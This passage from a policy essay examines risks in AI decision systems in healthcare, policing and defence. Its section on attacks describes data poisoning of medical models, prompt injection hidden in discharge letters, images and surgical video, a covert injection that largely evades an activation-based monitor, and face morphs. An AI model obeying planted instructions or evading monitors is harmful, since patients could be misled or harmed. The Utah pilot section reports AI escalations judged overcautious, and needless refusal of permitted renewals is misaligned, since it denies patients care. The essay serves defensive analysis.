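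On the evidence so far, WISeR is mainly a case of bad design. The contractors are doing what CMS asked, under a payment formula CMS wrote. It would count as misuse if records showed that a company denied requests it knew met Medicare's rules. CMS's letter about Virtix's denial patterns raises that possibility but doesn't prove it.

CMS has less excuse than this label suggests. In July 2025, six months before the launch, the American Medical Association warned the agency that paying companies for denials risked the refusal of necessary care. After such a warning, a designer cannot call the resulting harm unforeseeable. The distinction also affects the remedy, because if a dishonest contractor were punished and replaced, even an honest replacement would have the same incentive to deny care.

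### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A private insurer has a more direct incentive, because it keeps the money it doesn't spend on care. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023, families of patients sued, alleging that the company used the program's estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off coverage. That same month, the news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

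Most of what the public may learn will come from documents the court orders UnitedHealth to disclose. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over records of how it designed the tool, how it paid, evaluated and disciplined the relevant staff, and what its internal AI review board did. The order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing is suspicious, but the company could have tightened its policies in other ways over the same period.

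The surviving claims concern UnitedHealth's promise, in its insurance documents, that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court therefore considered the tool's source code and data irrelevant and let the company withhold them, so the trial may never establish whether the predictions were accurate. If the plaintiffs win, insurers will have a reason either to keep such promises or to remove them from their documents.

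The case is also moving slowly. In August 2026, lawyers were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients, and sets a target of around 6 December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. That would be more than four years after the families sued, and a patient who needs nursing care this month cannot wait that long.

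### Police searches without a proper purpose

Police databases suffer from both function creep and individual abuse. Function creep can involve thousands of searches by people who think they are doing their jobs. In January 2025, EFF disclosed that California police forces had reported 7,275 violations of the rules on state criminal databases in 2023. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department accounted for 6,789 of them, where staff had run prohibited searches to check applicants for concealed-gun permits.

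Networks of number plate cameras make the problem worse, because a force in one state can search cameras in other states. In May 2025 an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records released later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her.

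That search included data from cameras in Illinois, where the law restricts the use of license plate data in abortion and immigration cases. A state audit in August 2025 found that the camera company, Flock Safety, had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock acknowledged limited pilot programs with federal agencies and paused them. In February 2026, police in Mountain View, California, switched off their Flock cameras after an audit found that federal agencies had searched the city's data in 2024. The agencies had gained access through a setting that the police department said it had not approved.

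Individual officers have used the same cameras to follow people they know. The police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, tracked a former girlfriend and her new boyfriend 228 times in about four months of 2023, giving reasons such as a missing child or a drug investigation. In 2026 prosecutors charged a Milwaukee officer with making nearly 180 searches for someone he was dating and that person's former partner. According to the criminal complaint, one of the two discovered the searches on a public website that collects police search logs.

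People with authorized access can also misuse face databases. An officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned in 2024 after an audit found that he had used Clearview AI for personal searches. He had entered real case numbers to make the searches look legitimate.

Nobody knows how common such abuse is. The Associated Press counted more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which American officers were fired, resigned or were suspended for misusing databases. That is a minimum, because many forces don't look for abuse, and a chief who abuses the system may also be the person responsible for checking it.

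### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can try to prevent misuse by refusing to sell a system for certain purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. The contract prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for all lawful purposes. It said that it had no plans for either prohibited use, but that a supplier should not set the limits.

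Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department the same day.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Under those rulings, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies while the litigation continued.

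Defending Anthropic's refusal, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models aren't reliable enough to control weapons without a person, which a developer is well placed to judge. He also argued that the law has fallen behind the technology. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and internet use from data brokers, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A limit of "all lawful purposes" would therefore permit surveillance that legislators never considered.

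The government argues that it, rather than its suppliers, should have the authority to decide. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a programme's funding, but the public can't vote out a company's directors. A commander can't stop during an operation to ask for a supplier's approval. If today's supplier can forbid autonomous weapons, a future one could forbid the defence of an ally it dislikes. The Pentagon added that existing laws and its own directive already restrict surveillance and autonomous weapons.

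A company shouldn't be able to switch off a military system in the middle of an operation because it disagrees with the mission. But refusing to sell for a particular purpose doesn't give it that power, as long as it and the government agree on the limits before anyone depends on the product. The government remains free to buy elsewhere, as it did within hours. Punishing a supplier for refusing is harder to defend, since it discourages others from warning that their product is unsafe. The argument that elected government should decide the limits would be stronger if Congress had written them, but the Pentagon's directive is only an executive policy, which a president can have rewritten.

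### Purpose limits and search logs

Software can enforce some limits on insiders. A police database could refuse to run a search unless the officer enters the number of an open case assigned to them. That would stop searches made out of idle curiosity, but the Evansville officer used real case numbers. To stop those searches, the software would also have needed to compare the person in the picture with the people in the case file.

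Flock responded to the Illinois findings partly by blocking searches whose stated reason mentions abortion or immigration. An officer can get around this by typing "investigation" instead. A stronger limit would keep Illinois data away from agencies that haven't agreed to follow Illinois law, whatever reason they type.

A police force can also ask another agency to run a search on its behalf. After San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition, officers asked outside agencies for at least five searches, the *Washington Post* reported in 2024. A purpose limit therefore has to cover searches requested from other agencies, and every agency has to record on whose behalf it ran each search.

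Logs deter abuse only if somebody reads them. The Milwaukee searches were on record for months before one of the people involved found them. Checking a random sample takes much less work than reading every entry. If auditors check 1% of searches and an officer makes 180 improper ones, there is an 84% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If auditors recognise only half of the improper searches they examine, the chance of catching the officer is 59%. Sampling will almost certainly miss an officer who makes a single improper search, so auditors should also look for patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate without an arrest or a report.

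Auditing a sample of searches would take little time. EFF analysed records of about 12 million Flock searches by some 3,900 agencies over ten months. A 1% sample would average about 31 searches per agency, which would take less than three hours to check at five minutes each. The auditor should come from outside the force, because otherwise the Sedgwick chief could have approved his own searches.

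### Changing the incentives

Paying contractors for their work instead of its outcome would remove WISeR's main conflict of interest. Medicare already pays its regional claims processors according to the cost of their reviews. A fixed fee would tempt companies to hurry, however, because they would earn the same for a careless review as for a careful one. CMS could also penalize wrongful approvals and wrongful denials, based on a blind second review of randomly chosen cases.

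Penalties would have to be large to make wrong denials unprofitable. With the formula and the $1,000 treatment above, a wrong denial that nobody contests earns $237.50. If auditors re-examine 5% of denials and recognise every wrong one among them, the penalty for each one they find would have to exceed $4,750. WISeR's quality adjustment is far too small, since it reduces the payment by at most a tenth.

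Changing a contractor's pay also doesn't change what its client wants. An agency that hopes to save money can pay a flat fee and still renew the contracts of the companies that deny the most requests. The agency should therefore base renewals on measured accuracy and disregard the number of denials. An insurer such as UnitedHealth profits from lower spending however it pays its reviewers, so outside audits and penalties have to be the main safeguards.

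### Contract terms and whistleblowers

A contract can limit what a buyer does with a system, but the supplier can enforce those limits only if it can detect violations. A supplier may be unable to see how soldiers use its model on a classified network. It can keep some control by running the model on its own servers and employing engineers with security clearances, as OpenAI said it would under its Pentagon agreement.

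The wording of a contract also affects how well it prevents misuse. OpenAI published part of its agreement, which bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That limit weakens if officials loosen the policy. OpenAI said its contract preserves the standards in force when it signed, which would help, but the company might have to sue its own customer to enforce them.

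Employees can often see misuse that neither logs nor suppliers reveal, such as an instruction to meet a denial target. American law protects employees of federal contractors who report an abuse of authority or a danger to public health to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials, but not those who go to a journalist. The engineer who described WISeR to Think Global Health asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation. It is also uncertain whether the law covers the pilot's staff, because CMS took on their employers through a special payment model instead of an ordinary government purchase.

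Protection from dismissal achieves little if the person who receives the report wants the project to go ahead. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready, but CMS kept to the start date. Staff and suppliers need a way to report such problems to someone with no stake in the schedule, such as an inspector general with the power to delay a launch.

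## Protecting decisions from deception and attack

Outsiders often don't need an official login to attack a decision system. These systems learn from text that strangers wrote, and they assess people partly on photographs and forms that those people supplied. Someone who controls part of that material may be able to make a sound system harmful without breaking into it.

| Attack | What goes wrong | Example |
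|---|---|---|
| Corrupting training data (data poisoning) | The model learns something false before anyone uses it | A medical model repeats false claims about vaccines |
| Altering the input | The software receives a false picture of the case | A dummy tank appears in a targeting system as a real one |
| Planting instructions | The model obeys text that it should only have read | A line in a hospital letter makes a summary leave out a cancer |
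| Impersonation | The software takes one person for another | A stranger renews a patient's prescription |
| Flooding | Reviewers run out of time | Hundreds of fake requests delay the real ones |

### Why a rare fault can become a certain one

Safety estimates usually assume that faults happen at random. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares face recognition software at a setting where 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people wrongly match, according to its *FATE MORPH*. If 10,000 people each tried to travel on a random stranger's passport, about one would get through. But an attacker who found the one passport in 10,000 that matched could get through almost every time, even though the software's accuracy would be the same.

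Impostors can improve their chances of passing a selfie identity check simply by choosing a victim who is demographically similar to them. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 16 systems that compare a selfie with an identity document, using 1,632 volunteers. For the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. Only seven systems kept such matches to an acceptable level, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Paravision, one of the best performers, reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

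Attackers also undermine calculations that multiply probabilities. A fault tree may show that a dangerous refill request rarely gets past both the renewal software and the pharmacist, but an attacker who learns which request gets through can repeat it.

Safety and security staff need to analyse a system together. Working alone, a safety team may dismiss a fault as too rare to fix, and a security team may ignore the same fault because it exposes no confidential data. If an outsider could trigger a fault on purpose, the analysts should consider who would gain from triggering it and how much effort that would take, rather than how often it occurs by chance.

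### False medical facts in training data

Large language models learn from huge amounts of web text that nobody has fully checked. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how little false text it takes to damage such a model. They chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They then replaced some of the text in The Pile, a public collection of training text, with false articles written by another language model, and trained new models on the result.

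Researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text with false text, then tried smaller amounts. When false text made up 0.001% of all the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* reports that in one test, 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

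The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by its scores would have had no warning. Further training and more careful prompts didn't repair the damage. But the researchers put the false articles directly into the training data, so the study doesn't show how many would get past a developer's filtering.

Checking the answers worked better. Alber and colleagues built a program that picks out medical claims and compares them with a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. The study's combined accuracy score implies that about one in five of the program's flags fell on harmless text. The database also needs regular updating, or the program will flag good advice about new treatments.

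### Instructions hidden in records and images

Prompt injection means planting text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same form, with no formal way to tell them apart. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, planted instructions are often a more pressing concern than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents. An attacker who plants instructions doesn't have to wait for a developer to train a new model, and can target a single decision.

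*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models in 216 simulated conversations covering 12 medical scenarios. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 conversations with planted instructions and in 4 of the 108 without them.

Larger models did little better in a follow-up test. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Five attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and newer models have since replaced all three. The test also assumed that malicious code in the patient's browser had altered the messages. Such code could probably also change the answer on the screen, so the experiment is better evidence of how readily the models followed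 altered messages than of how an attack would happen.

Images can also carry instructions. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues studied this problem in cancer images (*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, 2025), and later work confirmed that it extends to video. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, 2026) gave four models 100 clips of operations and other procedures, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left in the body. Misleading text in the prompt lowered the best model's accuracy from 80% to 45%.

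In a smaller test with ten clips of bleeding, a false caption saying there was no bleeding cut the same model's accuracy from 100% to 77%. Asking the models to reason step by step was an unreliable defence. With the false caption, it raised one model's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered another's from 50% to 37%.

Some attacks leave nothing suspicious for a reviewer to notice. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters that made a model omit the patient's diseases from its summary. A second model checked for signs of manipulation and found them in only 2 of the 50 summaries. Two physicians who read a sample of such answers flagged almost none. A summary that leaves out a cancer can still read normally, so a doctor would have to check the original letter to find the omission.

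The researchers then translated the first model's internal activity into plain language, and the second model detected 49 of the 50 attacks from that description. But one covert form of attack made the first model recommend a particular drug in all 50 cases, and the monitor caught only 7. An attacker who knew about the monitor would naturally prefer that form. The monitor also flagged about 1 in 50 clean letters, and it needs access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital renting a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

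### Blended faces and forged documents

A face morph blends photographs of two people into one picture that resembles both. A passport office that accepts the picture issues a genuine passport that either person can use. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Busch, 2023) describes a case in Slovenia, where a professional service helped Albanian citizens apply for Slovenian passports and travel through Vienna and Warsaw to Canada.

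More accurate face recognition doesn't solve the problem of morphs. NIST found that over seven years leading companies' software became much better at recognising genuine travellers but improved little, if at all, at rejecting morphs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. People also struggle to detect them. The EINSTEIN Consortium's *The Morphing Attack* reports that border guards were about 64.7% accurate when comparing a possible morph with a second photograph, and face comparison experts 72.6%. Telling untrained observers about morphs helped only slightly, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

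Some specialised detectors examine only the submitted photograph. In NIST's tests, the best of these caught up to 100% of morphs made with software they had trained on, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photographs. Their accuracy could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. Averaging the two results would mislead a passport office, because the attacker chooses the software. Other detectors compare the submitted photograph with one known to be genuine. The best of these caught 72% to 90% of morphs and were more consistent across different software.

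Even a good detector produces many false alarms when morphs are rare. Suppose a passport office receives 1 million applications, 100 of them with morphs, and has a trusted photograph of every applicant. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would find 72 morphs and flag about 10,000 honest applicants, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. Nobody knows how many morphs are submitted, so an office can't tell in advance whether its own share of correct flags would be higher or lower.

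Forged documents can also deceive automated identity checks. The Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems for validating identity documents, and five accepted too many forgeries, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forged ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of forgeries.

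The department also tested 18 systems meant to tell a live face from a fake, such as a mask or a picture held up to the camera. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that one system let no fakes through but rejected about 6% of genuine users. At that rate, about 60,000 of every million genuine users would have to try again or prove their identity another way. Paravision's system rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users but let 1.7% of fakes through.

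Identity cards have a known layout and security features. A receipt, photograph or message uploaded with a crime report may have neither, so it is probably harder to screen with software. Language models can also add to false information. Hauke and colleagues cite research in which models elaborated on fabricated clinical details in 50% to 82% of cases. If a police force used a model to summarise reports, the summary could therefore make a false accusation more detailed and convincing.

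### Defences and their costs

The first defence is to prevent any single input from deciding a case. A renewal system can compare the patient's answers with the pharmacy's records, and a passport office can compare a new photograph with all the applicant's earlier ones. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) recommends layering such checks according to risk. These comparisons help only if the attacker can't alter both sources, and they delay honest people whose records disagree because of a clerical error or a change in appearance.

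Organisations should also check where their data came from. According to Busch, the strongest protection against morphs is to photograph passport applicants in person, as Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Hungary do. This prevents applicants from submitting a morph, which removes the need to detect one. But it also forces people to travel, which is hardest on disabled applicants and those in remote areas. Ngan and Grother suggest reducing this burden by using certified photographers at town halls or post offices. However, passports issued under the old rules can stay in use for years, and border officers still receive travellers from countries that accept submitted photographs.

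Hospitals can likewise take test results directly from the laboratory instead of accepting a file from the patient. A digital signature can show which laboratory sent a result and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the laboratory tested the right patient's blood.

The next step is to separate instructions from content. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that grant applicants often write the documents that the system reads. Doctors likewise write the requests they send to insurers. Organisations can convert every submission to one plain format and replace free text with fixed answers where possible. They should also give the software the same page that a person sees, because the text that software extracts from a document can differ from the visible page, as *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes.

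Fixed answer formats help, but *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) warns that planted instructions can still influence a model's decisions within them. If the only permitted answers are "approve" and "refuse", an attacker can still get the model to approve. Tick boxes can also leave a patient with no way to mention an unusual symptom.

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) proposes a more targeted defence for medical records. After the system reaches a decision, the defence separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements and instructions. If any judgement supports the decision, the defence checks each one against the findings, removes those that fail and has the system decide again. A planted instruction to prescribe a drug should fail unless the findings justify it. A forged test result might pass, because the defence relies on the findings to check everything else.

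Filters that look for planted instructions catch 60% to 80% of attempts, according to research cited by Hauke and colleagues. If a filter catches 80%, someone who makes five independent attempts has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. When a filter detects an attempt, the operator should therefore block the message and investigate the account, while allowing for the possibility that the user is honest and the alarm is false.

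Limiting the system's permissions reduces the damage from planted instructions that get through. A model that only summarises letters shouldn't be able to prescribe drugs or send records elsewhere. Hauke and colleagues note that a planted instruction can spread from one model to the next, so organisations that connect several models should restrict each one separately. But these limits don't prevent harm from actions the system is supposed to take. A model that only summarises letters can still leave a cancer out of a summary, and software that is allowed to renew prescriptions can renew one for an impostor.

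Designers should assume that an attacker has already compromised some part of the system. The operator should keep the original documents, an earlier version of the model and a record of which sources influenced each decision. If someone discovers that a source was forged, staff can find and recheck every decision that relied on it. However, storing this material gives thieves more sensitive information to steal.

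Review teams need a plan for attackers who flood them with alarms. Ngan and Grother describe a passport agency that sets its morph detector to produce no more false alarms than its staff can investigate each day. That is sensible when alarms come from ordinary errors. But if the agency makes the detector less sensitive whenever the queue grows, an attacker could submit suspicious photographs until real morphs get through more easily. The agency should keep the setting fixed during a surge, limit how many applications one account can submit, and bring in more reviewers.

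Honest applicants would still wait longer. An agency could give priority to people whose identity it has already confirmed, but first-time applicants, including some who urgently need to travel, would then wait longest. A hospital can't make every new patient wait, so it needs staff who can assess urgent cases without the software during an attack.

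## Testing, staged release and the safety case

A safeguard that seems sound in design can fail when patients, detectives or soldiers use the system. Staged release limits the damage by increasing a system's autonomy in steps, each dependent on the results of the last. Someone has to decide whether the results are good enough, and in several industries engineers must justify that decision in a written argument called a safety case. Utah's Doctronic pilot is a useful example because the state has published its testing plan and some early results.

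### From old records to acting alone

A cautious developer would take a system through five stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | The software decides old cases with known outcomes | Common errors, and differences between groups | Errors due to facts missing from the records |
| Silent running | The software decides live cases, but nobody sees its answers | Whether it still works on current cases | How staff and patients respond to its answers |
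| Review of every case | A person checks each decision before it takes effect | Errors that the reviewer can recognise, and practical problems | Rare errors, and what would happen without the reviewer |
| Review of samples | The software acts alone, and people check some decisions afterwards | Frequent errors among a larger number of people | Most individual errors |
| Autonomy | The software acts alone, and the operator watches for signs of trouble | Rare harms, once there are enough cases | Whether the old practice would have done better, unless some cases still go that way |

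An error in either of the first two stages harms nobody, so developers should find as many errors as they can there.

Doctronic tested its AI on 500 past urgent-care telehealth visits. According to Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the visits, and its first choice of diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic's two founders are among the study's eight authors. Urgent care mostly deals with new problems, whereas the decision to renew a prescription depends on what has changed since the drug was prescribed. In a more relevant test, the AI would decide old renewal requests using the information available on the day of each request, and researchers would count how often it approved a drug that a doctor soon stopped for safety reasons.

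Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model by running it silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians. Prescription renewals could be tested in the same way. Patients at an ordinary clinic would answer the AI's questions, while their own doctor, who can see their test results and notes, decided the request as usual. Comparing the two decisions would show how often the AI approves a drug because it lacks a fact that the doctor has. Under the Utah agreement, the AI goes from the urgent-care study to real prescriptions without this stage, although a doctor checks the first ones.

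A court can follow silent running with a randomised trial, as Dane County did when it showed judges the risk score in about half of cases. An army can test targeting software on old satellite images, or run it silently beside its analysts. But the last two stages would involve strikes that nobody had checked beforehand, so an army may have good reason to stop at the stage where a person checks every target.

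### Utah's three phases

Doctronic's testing plan is in Schedule B of the agreement signed in October 2025. In phase one, a licensed physician reviews every AI decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only afterwards. In phase three, they review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

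Accounts differ on how to count the first 250. Schedule B counts patients, without separating them by medicine. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also describes a separate count for each group of medicines. The approved list has at least nine drug classes, such as heart medicines and blood thinners, so counting by class would mean at least 2,250 reviews before the AI acted alone in all of them. A single count of 250 patients, spread over about 190 drugs, might include only one or two people taking a particular blood thinner.

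Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account of phase two, in which the company checks only 10% of cases. Counting by class and reviewing every case in phase two would be the safest combination. The state should publish the rule it applies, because patients and doctors can't otherwise tell how much a given drug has been checked.

The state set stricter terms for Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most 4 disagreements in the first phase and 9 in the second. Schedule B also makes agreement one of Doctronic's benchmarks, but doesn't specify the required rate.

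Passing Legion's first test would be weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if physicians would disagree with 3% of the software's decisions in the long run, it would have about a one in eight chance of passing. The threshold also treats every disagreement alike, so four disputes about dangerous approvals would be as acceptable as four about minor details. A second rule that any serious error stops the move to the next phase would address this. Still, officials chose Legion's figures before seeing its results, which makes a poor score harder to explain away.

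### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system makes a serious error in a share p of its decisions. The probability of seeing no serious error in n decisions is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

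With 95% confidence, the true rate is below this limit.

| Cases without a serious error | The true rate could still be as high as | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower than these upper limits, but a state that moves a system to the next phase after 250 clean cases accepts that about 1 renewal in 80 may contain a serious error.

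After one serious error, ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000. Both figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, it takes about 60,000 cases with no detected errors to rule out the same rate. The cases must also resemble those the system will handle later, so a record built mostly on allergy tablets provides little evidence about the system's safety with heart drugs.

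Updates cause a further difficulty because evidence from testing applies only to the version tested. Schedule B provides for regular updates and "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes to train the AI. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. A sensible rule would require each new version to repeat the tests on past data, and would send the system back to an earlier phase if the update changed how it makes decisions.

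Sampling in phase three adds cases quickly but misses most individual errors. If the AI makes five serious errors in a month, a random 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one, and a 5% sample has a 23% chance. Doctronic could improve on this by reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and fewer renewals of the safest. It would still need to sample the rest at random, because nobody can predict every kind of case the AI will get wrong.

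### Results from January to September 2026

In May, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests. When the AI recommended renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information. Reviewers considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

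Later figures are less favorable. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or at most 26%, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites records that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. The 72% presumably covers only requests that reached a decision, and others may have ended earlier because the patient failed an identity check or gave up. Whatever the reason, the system has so far saved patients and doctors much less trouble than one would expect from the 72% figure.

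Doctronic says its results show 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. The 97% comes from adding a second reviewer, who looked at the case when the first physician wanted more information. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The journalists' records include 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and in which both physicians disagreed with the AI. That is consistent with the remaining 3% if physicians reviewed about 430 renewals.

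This way of counting can only raise the score, because the second physician sees only the cases that the first one questioned. Suppose the second physician reviewed every case and also questioned 9%, including 3% that the first had questioned. At least one physician would then question 15% of cases, and both would approve the other 85%. A company could describe the same decisions as 97% or 85% approved, depending on whether it required one physician's approval or both. Both 91% and 97% are below the 98% threshold that the state set for Legion, though Legion's reviewers may not count a request for more information as a disagreement.

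The absence of adverse events is also weak evidence. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, a clean record is compatible with a harm rate of 0.5% or slightly more. Physicians reviewed prescriptions before pharmacies received them, so the record doesn't show what the AI would have done alone. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harmful outcomes it learns about, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company.

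After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians as at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside reviewer should rate the 13 renewals that both physicians disputed, since they are the best available evidence of what would have gone wrong without review.

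ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but the pilot was still in phase one in about August, according to Fierce Healthcare. It is unclear whether the company has since made the move. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that the agreement's first 12-month term began in October 2025, although prescription renewals started only in December, so the term ended in October 2026. The state may extend it once, by up to a year, but it is unclear whether it has.

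A longer pilot would help only if far more people used it. At a pace of fewer than 600 completed renewals in nine months, reaching 30,000 would take more than 37 years. If phase one does require 250 decisions in each of nine classes, it would take nearly three years at that pace, which is longer than the agreement could last even with the extension.

In October, Utah added three pilots with other companies, one of which covers initial prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Each pilot has its own terms, so this doesn't break the rules of Doctronic's pilot. But choosing a treatment for a first prescription is harder than checking an existing one, and a state following the logic of staged release would have waited for solid results on the easier task.

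### Agreement with doctors and absence of harm

Even a perfect agreement rate, the pilot's main measure, wouldn't show that patients were safe. The physicians in the five-month results judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so the measure can't detect what most worries the pilot's critics, patients leaving out relevant information. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney disease, neither the AI nor the physician knew about it, and the case counted as a success.

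The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. A physician who asks for a recent blood test may be showing ordinary caution about a drug that would have done no harm. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging because it suggests that much of the disagreement reflects differences between doctors, but it doesn't show whether the AI and the doctors make the same mistakes.

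The reviewers also work for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which Nonalgorithmic says is being done by ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. The clinicians' findings would be more credible if the clinicians judged each case before seeing the AI's recommendation and could consult the patient's full medical record in at least some cases.

To measure harm directly, researchers would follow patients for several months and count hospital visits, side effects and drugs that another doctor stopped. They would compare these patients with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions through a clinic, and with those who asked for a renewal but didn't get one. Comparison with the third group could show whether using the AI was safer than having no access to a doctor. After three months, the Office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit.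 It had scheduled most of these measurements for later phases.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications, given how many escalations reviewers thought overcautious. Those escalations made up about 9% of all cases, so tuning could have some benefit. But a system with a lower bar for approval would also approve some cases that it now rightly escalates, and the results so far would no longer apply to it. State officials wrote that they weren't rushing to reduce overcaution, which is the right priority while the sample is so small.

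### The medical board, the state and health records

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed the 20 April letter calling for the pilot's suspension. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects and new drug interactions.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and invited the board to review the data.

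The reply gives a good reason for not suspending phase one. It doesn't answer the board's objection to phases two and three, in which patients can receive a drug before any physician has looked at the request. The officials wrote that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two begins, but they didn't set a figure for this. The board is only advisory, so it can't prevent the move to phase two.

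On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's health record. The system checks a national database of prescriptions, which lacks test results and doctors' notes. The Office compared three options:

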